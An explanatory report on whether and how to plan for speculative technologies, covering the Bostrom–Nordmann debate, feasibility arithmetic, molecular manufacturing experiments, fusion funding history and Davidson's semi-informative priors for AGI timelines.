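# When speculative technologies under active research deserve serious planning

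## What is being decided, and why it is disputed

Governments, foundations and research bodies sometimes have to decide whether to prepare for a technology that does not exist and may never exist. A health ministry may wonder whether to draft rules for brain implants that would improve the memory of healthy people, although nobody can yet make one. If the implant arrives and the ministry has no rules, patients may be harmed. If it never arrives, the ministry has used staff time that could have gone to an existing problem.

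Most of the argument has been about advanced AI and cognitive enhancement. Advanced AI means AI able to do most human intellectual work. Cognitive enhancement means raising a healthy person's mental abilities by drugs, brain stimulation, implants or genetic means. In *Welcome to a world of exponential change* (2006), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made a short and much-disputed case for thinking about such technologies early. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, attacked that case and the wider habit of mind he saw behind it in *If and Then* (2007). Both men wrote before the present generation of AI systems existed, but they disagreed about how much anyone may conclude from the mere possibility of a technology, and planners face that question with each new technology.

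### Terms

A few terms need fixed meanings. The examples all concern one imaginary memory implant, and the figures in them are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative technology | A technology that does not yet exist and needs at least one unachieved scientific or engineering advance | An implant that doubles how much a healthy adult can memorise in a day |
| Active pursuit | Funded work by identifiable people whose stated aim is to build the technology or a necessary part of it | A laboratory with a budget and named staff that says it is building the implant |
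| Planning attention | Time, money and political effort that people spend preparing for a technology before it arrives | Two civil servants take a year to draft licensing rules for the implant |
| Reference class | A set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate | Earlier brain implants that entered human trials, with a count of how many reached the market |
| Arrival estimate | A probability that a defined technology will exist by a stated year | A 15 per cent chance that the implant is on sale by 2045 |

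In this report, a "speculative" technology may have any likelihood of arriving, from near zero to near certainty. An arrival estimate needs a definition, a year and a probability, and many published predictions lack at least one of them.

### Bostrom's argument about 2050

Bostrom wrote his essay for Paul Miller and James Wilsdon's collection *Better humans?* (2006), which the London think tank Demos published. The editors thought genetic changes to children, implants and much longer lives might become commonplace within thirty years, and they asked how citizens and policy-makers should respond.

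Bostrom thought that assuming AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He argued that anyone who describes the world of 2050 without human-level AI is therefore making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". He concluded that it is important to consider the alternative, that people will build intelligent machines within fifty years.

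Bostrom had used nearly the same words six years earlier in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), where he gave his reasons. He defined "intelligent" as having the general-purpose smartness that people pride themselves on, which is looser than the definition of advanced AI above. He split the problem into input and output devices, hardware, and software. He counted the devices as solved because cameras, speakers and robotic arms already existed.

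His figures for hardware included estimates of the brain's processing power, which ranged from 100 million to 100 billion MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The fastest supercomputer of the day ran at about 10 million. He expected IBM's next machine, Blue Gene, to exceed 1 billion around 2005. The top estimate for the brain was 100 times higher than that, or between six and seven doublings. If speed doubled every two years, the best computer would reach it before 2019.

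Software had no such trend. Bostrom took the human brain as proof that a solution exists, and he described two ways to copy it. Researchers might learn the brain's architecture and learning rules from neuroscience, then build a system that learns as a toddler does. Or they might scan a preserved brain in fine detail and simulate it, which would not require insight into how thinking works. He called these plausibility arguments and conceded that nobody could rigorously predict the time-scale.

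The essay therefore offers a calculation for one half of the problem and a sketch for the other, and together they don't give a probability for 2050. Bostrom concluded only that there was "no warrant for dismissing" the possibility and that it deserved serious attention.

A careless reader can mistake this modest conclusion for a much stronger one. Bostrom's three steps support considering human-level AI by 2050, but they do not show that a ministry should expect it or fund preparations for it. To consider it, the ministry need only give it a few pages in a long-range review. To expect it, the ministry would have to think it more likely than not. To decide whether to fund preparations, the ministry would need some view of the probability, of what early work could achieve, and of what the same money would do elsewhere.

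Even the modest conclusion depends partly on a premise about stakes. Many possibilities for 2050 can't be ruled out but don't merit serious consideration. Bostrom thought this one did because he expected that people could copy machine minds at almost no cost, machines would soon pass the human level, research in every field would speed up, and the machines might act on plans of their own. A reader who doubts those consequences has less reason to consider the possibility, whatever its probability.

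### Nordmann's objections

Nordmann described how an "if this, then that" sentence can go wrong. A writer begins with a development that is merely possible, moves to a consequence that needs attention now, and by the end of the sentence is treating the development as if it were on its way. Nordmann called this foreshortening the conditional, and said that through it "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

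His clearest example was ageing. He granted that if people could ever stop ageing, they would face a real question about whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. In the foreshortened version of the argument, anyone who doubts that research will deliver immortality within a relevant time already counts as complicit in murder. This turns a question about a possible future into a duty to support a research programme today, however remote its success.

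An extrapolated trend can also make a speculative technology seem likely without any argument that it is. Nordmann quoted draft minutes from a workshop on links between brains and computers. In 2002 paralysed patients could spell out words through such a link at 2 bits a minute; four years later the rate was 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. Assuming "a similar rate of progress", the drafters gave 2020 as a date by which the link might approach the speed of natural speech. Nordmann complained that they neither defended the extrapolation nor questioned it. He added that they had extrapolated the wrong quantity, since faster spelling does not lead to a machine that picks up thoughts.

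The two measurements are not enough to predict when the link will reach the speed of speech, because exponential and linear growth both fit them. Speech at 150 words a minute, with five letters a word and eight bits a letter, is 6,000 bits a minute. The link would reach that rate around 2013 if its speed kept multiplying by twenty every four years, but it would take more than six hundred years if it kept gaining 9.5 bits a minute each year. The phrase "might be achieved by 2020" has no probability attached, so it is not an estimate of the arrival date.

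His other main charge concerned the burden of proof. In 2006 Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord had published an article in the journal *Ethics* on status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things as they are. On Nordmann's account, they suggested that this bias may explain much of the opposition to human enhancement, and they offered a way to detect it, which is to ask people who oppose raising human intelligence whether they would also oppose lowering it. Someone who opposes both seems to believe that intelligence is now at exactly its best level, which would be a strange coincidence, and should explain why.

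Nordmann thought the bias argument put the burden of proof on the wrong people. Someone who wants society to act on global warming has to produce evidence of the threat, but here the people who decline to prepare for an unknown future of cognitive enhancement have to justify themselves, if only by showing that they are unbiased. He compared this to demanding that biologists either prove evolution absolutely or accept creationism as one more unproven theory. He equally criticized opponents of enhancement who accept that burden and write long arguments against something nobody can do.

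This charge is only partly right. By Nordmann's own description, the test for status quo bias concerns whether higher intelligence would be good, not whether anyone can produce it. A person could pass the test, welcome enhancement in principle, and still think every proposed method will fail. Anyone who used the bias argument to show that enhancement deserves a budget would therefore be shifting the burden of proof, because the argument doesn't address how likely enhancement is. But someone can ask people why they object to enhancement without demanding that they prepare for it.

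The ordinary rule for spending seems right here too. Whoever wants planning attention for a technology should make the case for it, since other projects compete for the same resources. But no estimate of how likely the technology is should be accepted by default. An official who says the chance of human-level AI by 2050 is practically nil needs to support that claim as much as someone who says it is 60 per cent.

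### What "not known to be impossible" supports

Nordmann read the 2050 passage as inferring equal probability from a lack of certainty. That reading is too harsh, because Bostrom compared two assumptions and found neither warranted, which someone who puts the chance at 3 per cent can accept. Nordmann came closer to the text when he restated the argument more plainly as the claim that if we cannot be sure something is impossible, we have reason enough to take it seriously. The 2006 passage alone offers little more than this, although the 2000 essay also gave hardware figures.

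If a technology is not known to be impossible, a planner may not set its probability at zero. Nordmann's criticism does not refute Bostrom on this point. Long-range plans often assume a probability of zero without saying so. A ministry that projects pensions or school places to 2050 and leaves out advanced AI has in effect used a figure near zero, and it should be able to explain why.

The premise does not establish a probability above zero, a date, or a ranking among possibilities. Nordmann cites other people's calls to prepare for machines that read private thoughts, for molecular manufacturing within 20 to 50 years with global abundance to follow, and for human lives of indefinite length. A planner who excludes only what is known to be impossible will accept all of these and have no basis for choosing which to work on first. That is a poor way to ration attention, which Nordmann regarded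 as scarce.

Dismissing a technology just because it is improbable is also a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early work on a technology would prevent 200 units of harm if the technology arrives, and that the same effort would do 4 units of good elsewhere. Early work is then the better use of effort whenever the chance of arrival is above 2 per cent. It would be worthwhile at a 10 per cent chance, but showing that the chance is above zero would not be enough to justify it, so both sceptics and believers need an estimate to settle the argument. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) raises the same difficulty about the word "risk", which usually means probability multiplied by impact and has no clear meaning when the probability is unknown.

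### The contrast with global warming

Nordmann accepted some concerns about the future, and he used global warming as his example of how to proceed. He wrote that publics and politicians first took care to convince themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, which did not require them to assume new capabilities or breakthroughs in basic science. They waited until then to look for political measures and specific technical programmes to slow the trend, though he doubted that they were doing enough. He observed that nobody was asking for an ethics of life under water.

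Nordmann compared the claims he attacked with a sentence about the Netherlands that has the same grammar: "If current warming trends continue, the country will be submerged within a few decades." People responded to it differently, asking whether there was reason to believe the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them. Both questions are about the present. For Nordmann, foreshortening is partly the failure to examine present conditions in this way.

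The advice to check the "if" before spending on the "then" is hard to fault as advice about order, but it is harder to apply as a standard of evidence. A climate model starts from measured conditions and known physics, whereas a speculative technology by definition needs an advance that nobody has made. If planners had to wait until no breakthrough was outstanding, they could never plan for a speculative technology, because it would no longer be speculative. Waiting may do little harm where preparation is quick, but it may do a great deal where preparation takes fifteen years and the last advance comes two years before the product. The comparison with climate models therefore supports looking for evidence in the present, but planners who cannot have a physical model still need to decide what other evidence would be enough.

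Nordmann himself wrote that a reasonable extrapolation can be recognised by the fact that it underwrites currently funded research. He wanted critics to question the vision that guides such research and saw no need for them to debate its imagined results. Still, this test brings him closer to the believers than the tone of his article suggests, since anyone can check whether a technology is being actively pursued now. According to *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, even critics of speculative ethics admit that controlled speculation is essential. They object to assessing specific consequences of a concrete technology when its development has barely begun.

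### Policy in the dark

Bostrom was less confident about consequences than his critics might suggest. In a précis, *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), he imagined a funder, regulator, policy-maker or voter who has a part in what may become a technological revolution and wants to act responsibly. He asked what morality requires of such a person, what it merely permits, and what they would need to find out. He thought applied ethics offered very little guidance on these questions.

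He proposed applying present-day assessment methods to past revolutions. An assessor of Gutenberg's press would have had to foresee the Reformation, the scientific revolution, mass literacy and, centuries later, the mass printing of *Mein Kampf*. An assessor of ARPANET, a Cold War American military network, would have had to foresee the Internet. He suggested the exercise might make people more modest about predicting long-term effects.

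Bostrom's *Technological revolutions: Ethics and policy in the dark* (2007) discusses three difficulties. Nobody can predict the long-run effects of a technological revolution, and it is unclear how far human decisions bring one about. A revolution may also change culture, and perhaps human nature, along with material conditions. This last difficulty is especially awkward for planners, who have to judge the outcome by values that the outcome may change.

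These difficulties weaken the case for making detailed plans for a distant world much more than the case for improving the institutions that will have to cope with it. The précis leans towards improving institutions, through better ways to gather information, make decisions about regulation and research funding, and carry out those decisions.

Planning also assumes that decisions make some difference. *No Future for Nanotechnology?* (Nordmann, 2008) describes three views of the future distinguished by the German technology assessor Armin Grunwald. On the prognostic view, the future is already given and the task is to foresee it. On the shaping view, the future is open and people make it through their decisions. On the evolutionary view, nobody can derive the future from the past, but the past limits what anyone can do. Grunwald noticed that, absurdly, a perfect forecast would be useless on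 the prognostic view because nobody could act on it. He held that people who have to act must suppose they can shape technical development, even if that belief later proves illusory. Planners should therefore treat estimates of when a technology will arrive as provisional, since funding and regulation may change the date.

### The planner's questions in order

Miller and Wilsdon's introduction to their collection raised the problem of hype and then made three practical suggestions, including early public engagement and a look at demographic effects. Nordmann objected that all three assumed that radical enhancement would arrive. He said the first suggestion should have been to find out precisely which new capabilities people might face. His objection is a good guide to the order of planning questions, because a planner who answers a later question first has usually assumed the answers to the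 earlier ones.

1. Could anyone build it? The planner needs a definition firm enough to tell success from failure, and reason to think that engineers could do the thing as well as that physics allows it. If the answer is a well-supported no, the inquiry can stop here.
2. Who is building it? Names, budgets and stated aims separate active pursuit from talk.
3. When might it arrive? The answer should be a probability for a stated year, or several probabilities for several years.
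4. How good is that estimate? Forecasters who used similar methods over similar spans have left a record, and it may be a reason to widen the range or shift it.
5. Does planning now beat planning later? A likely technology can still be worth leaving alone for ten years, if preparation is quick or if more will be known by then.
6. What kind of planning? One official who reads the research twice a year is a plan, and so is a new regulator with its own laboratory. The choice depends on how much the earlier answers can bear.

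## Defining the technology and checking that it could be built

We can judge whether a technology could be built only after defining what would count as building it. "A memory implant" is too loose a definition, because a device that raised test scores by 1 per cent for an afternoon would qualify. "An implant that doubles how much a healthy adult can memorise in a day" is better, because an outsider could observe the result, but the definition should also include how long the memories must last. Similarly, "able to do most human intellectual work" becomes observable once someone lists the occupations, finds judges who do not know whether a person or a machine did the work, and sets a maximum cost.

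The next step is to list the advances that the capability requires and sort them into three groups: already demonstrated, no known obstacle, and unknown. An advance has no known obstacle if a competent person can describe how to achieve it and nobody has found a reason the method should fail. It is unknown if nobody can yet describe a method that ought to work. The table is a rough first attempt at this for the two main cases.

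| Technology | Demonstrated | No known obstacle | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Conversing in ordinary language; writing working software | Finishing a project of several weeks without supervision | Whether present methods can give sound judgement in work where results take years to appear |
| Memory implant | Electrodes in a patient's brain that change movement or mood | Electrodes that reach many more cells | Which changes in brain activity would improve a healthy memory |

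Deep-brain stimulation is the part of the memory implant that has already been demonstrated, and Nordmann described it as already helping patients with tremor or severe depression. That success does little for the implant's prospects, because even perfect electrodes are useless for memory while nobody knows what signal to send through them.

### Physical and technical possibility

Nordmann distinguished what is physically possible, meaning anything that does not contradict the laws of nature, from what is technically possible, meaning anything people can build. He drew on the philosopher Alasdair Urquhart, who wanted philosophers of mind to count the computing resources their imagined machines would use. For example, a program that converses by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say is easy to define mathematically. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup>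 strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Although most of those strings are gibberish, real conversations also run far beyond twenty words, so nobody will ever build such a table of replies.

Nordmann thought that many promises about nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, assumed without argument that what was physically possible was also technically possible. *Against nanoethics*, a post by the physicist Richard Jones on the blog Soft Machines, reports that Nordmann wanted remedies including an academy report on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility, and engineers brave enough to say in public which physically possible things they could also make.

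An existing example of a capability proves that the capability is physically possible. For intelligence, Bostrom relied on the example of the human brain. The brain doesn't show that engineers can build an intelligent system soon, or at all, because it evolved over hundreds of millions of years and engineers have no design for it to follow.

For cognitive enhancement, the evidence from nature is the variation between people. Some people remember far more than others, so a human brain can have a memory well above average. This doesn't show that a memory better than any human has ever had is possible, or that a treatment could give an adult an ability someone else has had since childhood, since the two brains may have developed differently from the start.

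Advocates of molecular machines also rely on an existence proof. Zyvex Labs, an American nanotechnology company, cites living cells as empirical proof that such machines work, but its stated goal is to make a broader variety of materials and products than nature provides. Cells are evidence only for the products they make themselves, in water. Much of the dispute over molecular manufacturing has been about whether molecular machines could make other products, which requires separate evidence.

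### The arithmetic of steps and routes

Suppose a technology needs five advances, each with an 80 per cent chance of success regardless of whether the others succeed. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the technology is about twice as likely to fail as to succeed, even though each advance is likely.

Alternative routes to a technology, by contrast, raise the chance that it can be built. If three independent routes each have a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, which leaves about a 49 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. It can therefore be wrong to dismiss a technology even if each proposed route will probably fail.

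Steps and routes are rarely independent, because they share theories, instruments, funders and staff. Compared with independence, these shared causes raise the chance that every step in a chain succeeds and lower the chance that at least one of several routes works. Suppose there is an even chance that the theory behind all five steps is correct. If it is, every step succeeds; if it isn't, each has a 60 per cent chance. Each step still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is 54 per cent, up from 33 per cent if they were independent. Suppose also that there is an even chance that one hidden obstacle blocks all three routes, and that without it each route has a 40 per cent chance. Each route still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 39 per cent, down from 49 per cent if they were independent.

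A planner can avoid assuming that steps are independent by estimating the chance of each one given that the earlier ones have succeeded, then multiplying those figures. The result still depends on how the list of steps is drawn up. A sceptic who splits one step into six and gives each a cautious 90 per cent cuts the chance of the original step to 53 per cent without learning anything about it. An enthusiast can inflate the overall estimate just as easily by adding vague alternative routes.

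### Molecular manufacturing, 1981 to 2003

Molecular manufacturing is a proposal to build objects, including large ones, with machines that join reactive molecules at precisely chosen places. Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* traces the idea to the American engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed in 1981 to control where molecules react by positioning them mechanically. In 1986 he gave the name "assembler" to a device that could bond atoms in "virtually any stable pattern". He published a technical book on the subject, *Nanosystems*, in 1992.

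Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. He designs machines that nobody has the tools to make and uses accepted physics to calculate whether they would work. He compared his studies to work on spaceflight before Sputnik and on nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. If the calculations are right, the method can establish physical possibility but not technical possibility, because the designer leaves out how anyone would get from present tools to the machine.

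The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, which are cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control the atoms in a reaction, that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, and that the atoms would stick to them. Smalley and Drexler then exchanged four letters, which Baum (2003) introduced for *Chemical & Engineering News* in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

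Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, much as enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machinery) bring molecules together without gripping each atom. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and that living things have never made a silicon crystal or steel. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like chemistry that works without water, which chemists had failed to find for centuries, Smalley wrote that he should explain it.

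Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that conveyors and positioning arms would replace solvents and random motion. He argued that most unwanted reactions would never start because the arms would keep molecules apart until the right moment. He expected a million or more reactions a second, as reliable as a computer's switches. Smalley closed by saying that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that would work reliably this way were bound to form "a very, very short list".

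Smalley and Drexler both overreached. Smalley wrongly took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a sign that he secretly agreed the idea could not work. Smalley's claim about water was also too strong, since the US National Research Council later pointed out that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. In a 2004 letter, reprinted in Foresight's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse that claim. But Drexler's own figures for speed and reliability came from theory alone. Neither man had experimental results showing how many reactions work when a machine pushes molecules together, or how often they work.

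### The 2006 review and the planning groups

In *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, an early report for the American research organisation RAND, Nelson and Shipbaugh concluded that much basic research was needed before anyone could realistically assess the technology's long-term prospects, and they recommended a careful feasibility study. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) came closest to providing one.

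In a 2003 law, Congress had asked the Council to study something easier, "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules form patterns without outside direction, as water does when it freezes. The committee found this feasible because manufacturers already made membranes and simple sensors that way. It then chose to consider machines that could build complex systems with molecular precision. It warned that errors in assembling individual parts add up, so beyond some level of complexity, a process without error correction produces almost nothing that works.

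The committee said that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rate, speed or energy efficiency of molecular manufacturing systems, but it did not call them impossible. Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally, and a model showing that a structure would be stable does not show how to make it. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovski's 1903 paper on rockets and to studies of space elevators. This comparison fairly left the question open, because rockets later flew and nobody has built a space elevator. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory.

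Drexler's supporters could accept that verdict. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* stressed that the committee had made specific suggestions for how to proceed.

By then several groups were preparing for molecular manufacturing. Drexler had co-founded the Foresight Institute to help society get ready for advanced technologies. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology offered the scenarios in *Nano Tomorrows* as a way to test policies, and expressly not as predictions. In *Time and Nanotech*, Chris Phoenix agreed that ordinary nanoscale products should not be confused with molecular manufacturing, but thought it wrong to ignore molecular manufacturing when some scientists believed it workable and many were unsure. That is a reasonable argument for monitoring the technology, but not for planning for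 global abundance.

### What the laboratories have shown since

Experimental work grew slowly. In *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, Drexler (2015) told a US Department of Energy workshop that positioning machines could serve as platforms for a growing range of chemistries and components. The department also backed a project to sharpen a microscope tip by pulling off its defective atoms one at a time.

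The most direct tests have come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp needle over a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. The company inverts this arrangement by standing tall molecules on a silicon surface and moving a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule is both the needle that images the chip and the tool that adds carbon to it.

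To make one transfer, the researchers remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to create a reactive site, then strip the tool molecule of its protective iodine atom. They switch off the voltage and bring the surfaces together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt, until the tool molecule's pair of carbon atoms bonds to the silicon. When they pull back, the pair breaks away from the tool and stays on the chip. They work at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and each transfer uses up one tool molecule. With nine transfers they drew an X of 18 carbon atoms.

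They also built an eight-carbon pattern in four transfers, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent. They measured each rate from the correct starting structure, so the rates can be multiplied without assuming that the transfers are independent, which gives about 70 per cent for the whole sequence. At the same average rate, a sequence of 100 transfers without error correction would succeed about once in 6,500 attempts. A product that took a million steps would have an even chance of being flawless only if the error rate were below one per million steps.

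Better tools can raise the rates considerably. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same kind of tool on bare silicon, where it delivered its carbon in 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. With this tool, they could aim for a particular structure through only about five steps. They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon, replacing its germanium atom with carbon and changing its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, which let them remove about ten atoms in sequence. They could also remove some stray silicon atoms, which they called a preliminary form of error correction.

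Both papers are the company's own preprints, so outside researchers still need to confirm the yields. If the results hold up, they weaken one part of Smalley's case, because carbon bonded to silicon and to carbon where the researchers wanted it, in a vacuum, without water or enzymes. But the list of reliable reactions is still very short, as he predicted. Drexler's rate of a million reactions a second is still only a calculation, and nobody has shown how tools like these could make more tools. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic account, accepts that the experiments do not amount to an assembler. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) likewise calls them a step closer.

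Forty-five years after the first proposal, mechanical placement of a few kinds of atom counts as "demonstrated", while speed, scale and a wide range of products are still "unknown". The planning groups could reasonably argue that the technology was physically possible, but they had little evidence that anyone could build it. The committee's refusal to predict has held up better than either man's confident claims.

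### Definitions that shift

Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" for assemblers, but others then applied it to almost anything small. The New Atlantis (2004), an American magazine, claimed that politicians discussing the field's industrial promise had Drexler's machines in mind, while the mainstream industry had far more modest aims, such as stain-free trousers. When the term is this loose, believers can cite such products as proof that nanotechnology has arrived, and legislators can end up funding a different technology from the one they intended.

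Drexler's description also changed. He told Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, that his proposal does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object, which sounds narrower than "virtually any stable pattern". But his 1986 book had already said that some possible objects would be out of reach. He had also published designs for desktop factories in 1992, nine years before Smalley's article, so he did not invent them to avoid its criticism. Smalley changed his objection too, from fingers to water and then to the complexity of chemistry in general.

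Changing a design in response to criticism is normal engineering, but problems arise when someone applies a forecast made for the old design to the new one, or lowers the standard after seeing the results. A planner can guard against both by writing down a dated definition and making a new estimate whenever the definition changes. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group working towards Drexler's goal, gives a definition that would support this kind of check: a compact system, perhaps small enough for a desktop, that turns simple hydrocarbons into large, atomically precise products.

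### Spectacles, schools and radical enhancement

Sometimes the definition stays the same, but the evidence is about a different technology. The American bioethicist Arthur Caplan wrote in Miller and Wilsdon's collection that humans have always tried to transcend their nature, citing agriculture, plumbing, clothes and transport. *Can technology make us more or less human?* (spiked, 2006) quotes him as seeing nothing wrong in trying to be "stronger, faster or smarter". The philosopher John Harris has argued along similar lines. On this view, radical enhancement continues a long series of successful technologies.

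Nordmann called this conflation, because plumbing, railways, spectacles and education are not evidence that anyone can remove the limits of human bodies and minds. Plumbing and railways made the world easier for people who still had those limits. Spectacles bend light to suit a weak eye without strengthening it. Education helps people use the abilities they have.

This is right as a point about evidence. The success of spectacles shows that people understood enough optics to correct an image. Neither that success nor the success of schools is a reason to change the "unknown" entry for the memory implant.

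Nordmann's dividing line is less reliable. A vaccine changes the body and keeps working without a device, yet he counted vaccination among the technologies that merely help people get further with their limited means. He admitted that this claim would invite counter-examples, and he said the distinction was between attitudes to technology, regardless of the size of the change. Two people could therefore agree on everything an implant does and still classify it differently.

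The case for continuity is much stronger in ethics. The New Atlantis' *The Case for Enhancing People* cites Sarah Chan and John Harris's definition of enhancement as any intervention that increases people's general capabilities for flourishing, which includes spectacles, schooling and implants. Someone who objects to implants only because they are artificial then has to explain why spectacles are acceptable. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* also finds the boundary between therapy and enhancement problematic. This matters for planning because a treatment developed for patients could gradually spread to healthy people, and a ministry watching only for a radical new device might not notice.

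Continuity with an existing technology can also be evidence that a new one is feasible, when both work by the same mechanism. In *Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg think that improving on evolution is practically feasible in many cases, though they accept some truth in the view that people should not expect to outdo it. If a drug strengthens memory in patients through a known chemical pathway, that is some evidence that it might do so in healthy people, who have the same pathway. It is weaker evidence that a drug could double a healthy memory, because the pathway may already be working near its limit.

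## Measuring the research effort and setting a starting probability

Once a planner has a firm definition of the technology and some reason to think it is possible, they should find out who is trying to build it. An outsider can look for five signs of active pursuit. A group working on the technology should have a written aim, named researchers who spend most of their working time on it, and money that a funder has committed. More than one independent group should be at work, so that the effort continues if one goes bankrupt or follows a mistaken idea. People outside the field should also be able to check some measure of progress.

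Funding figures need the most careful interpretation, partly because funders sometimes follow publicity. Money budgeted under a technology's name can also pay for other work, as happened with "nanotechnology". Molecular manufacturing research has a stated goal, staff and published success rates, but it scores poorly on independence because the most direct experiments come from one company.

These signs show that people are making an effort, but not that the effort will succeed. Alchemists wrote down their aim, worked at it for years, took money from princes and were active in many countries, but they had no way to tell whether they were getting closer to making gold.

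### Fusion and the budget nobody provided

Controlled fusion joins light atomic nuclei to release energy, as the sun does. Researchers have tried to generate electricity from it since the 1950s, and fusion has all five signs. Its measure of progress is gain, the energy the reaction releases divided by the energy that reaches the fuel to start it.

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a programme plan for magnetic fusion, in which magnetic fields hold the hot fuel in place. The planners described five levels of funding, with a demonstration power plant in 1990 at the highest level, 1998 at the middle one and 2005 at the second lowest. At the lowest level, they thought a practical reactor might never be built. Actual budgets grew for a few years and then shrank, and by the 1990s the United States was spending less each year, after inflation, than the lowest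 level in the plan.

The 1976 fusion planners set dates that depended on money Congress did not provide, so the common joke that fusion is always thirty years away is unfair to them. But nobody knows whether that money would have produced a plant by 1998, because it was never spent.

The physics has advanced anyway. The Joint European Torus, a magnetic machine in England, reached a gain of about 0.67 in 1997. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers, delivered 2.05 megajoules to its target and got 3.15 back, the first laboratory gain above 1. In April 2025 it got 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of just over 4. But the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the fusion energy from the 2025 shot was only about 3 per cent of the energy drawn. The US government also built the facility mainly for nuclear weapons research, so only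 part of its budget counts as active pursuit of a power plant.

Fusion research has been failing for about seven decades, but it has received much less money than the 1976 planners thought it needed. Whether it has had a long and fair trial therefore depends on whether one counts years or money. A planner faces the same choice between years and resources when trying to turn a history of failure into a probability.

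### From past failures to a probability

The fullest attempt to do this for advanced AI is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), published by Open Philanthropy while he worked there. He forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can match any person at almost every kind of mental work at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe about AGI if they had been isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began at a workshop at Dartmouth College. Each year this person hears only how much effort researchers have made and whether they have succeeded. The answer is a starting probability, which the person can revise after looking at the technology itself.

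Davidson began from a rule by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. His rule works as if you had already seen one success and one failure before the first day.

Davidson kept the imaginary success but allowed more imaginary failures. Call their number *b*. The first real trial then has a chance of 1/(1 + *b*), which is the first-trial probability. Each real failure adds one to the bottom of the fraction, so after *n* failures the next trial has a chance of 1/(1 + *b* + *n*). To find the chance of success at some point in the next *m* trials, one multiplies together the chances that each of them fails and subtracts the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

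chance of success in the next *m* trials = *m* / (*b* + *n* + *m*)

If each year from 1956 to 2020 is a trial, AI has had 64 failures, and the period to the end of 2036 contains 16 more trials. Laplace's rule sets *b* at 1, which gives a probability of success in that period of 16/81, or about 20 per cent. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, *b* is 299 and the probability is 16/379, or about 4.2 per cent.

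Laplace's rule suits a person who knows nothing about research, but everyone knows something about it. The rule implies that the Dartmouth scientists had an even chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. It also gives different answers for the same research depending on the unit of time. If each month is a trial, rather than each year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99 per cent.

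Choosing a first-trial probability of 1/300 means judging that, before any work began, the project was as likely as not to take more than 299 years. With no failures yet, the formula gives an even chance of success when *m* equals *b*, which is 299 here.

The number of imaginary successes controls how fast failure changes the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of work fail. With one imaginary success, the yearly chance falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a success, it falls to 1/600. Davidson thought this far too large a change, since 50 failures are not surprising when each year had only a 1 per cent chance. With ten successes, it falls only to 1/105, which he thought too small a change. He preferred values between a half and one, a range in which the choice makes little difference. Using a half lowers the 4.2 per cent to 3.6 per cent.

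The start date also matters less than one might expect. If serious work began in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable for a very large project, the estimate for 2036 is 4.8 per cent. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a full trial lowers it to 0.22 per cent, but this gives a Bronze Age year the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted earlier years by population, economic growth or technical progress, the period before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 trials, and the estimate was about 3 per cent.

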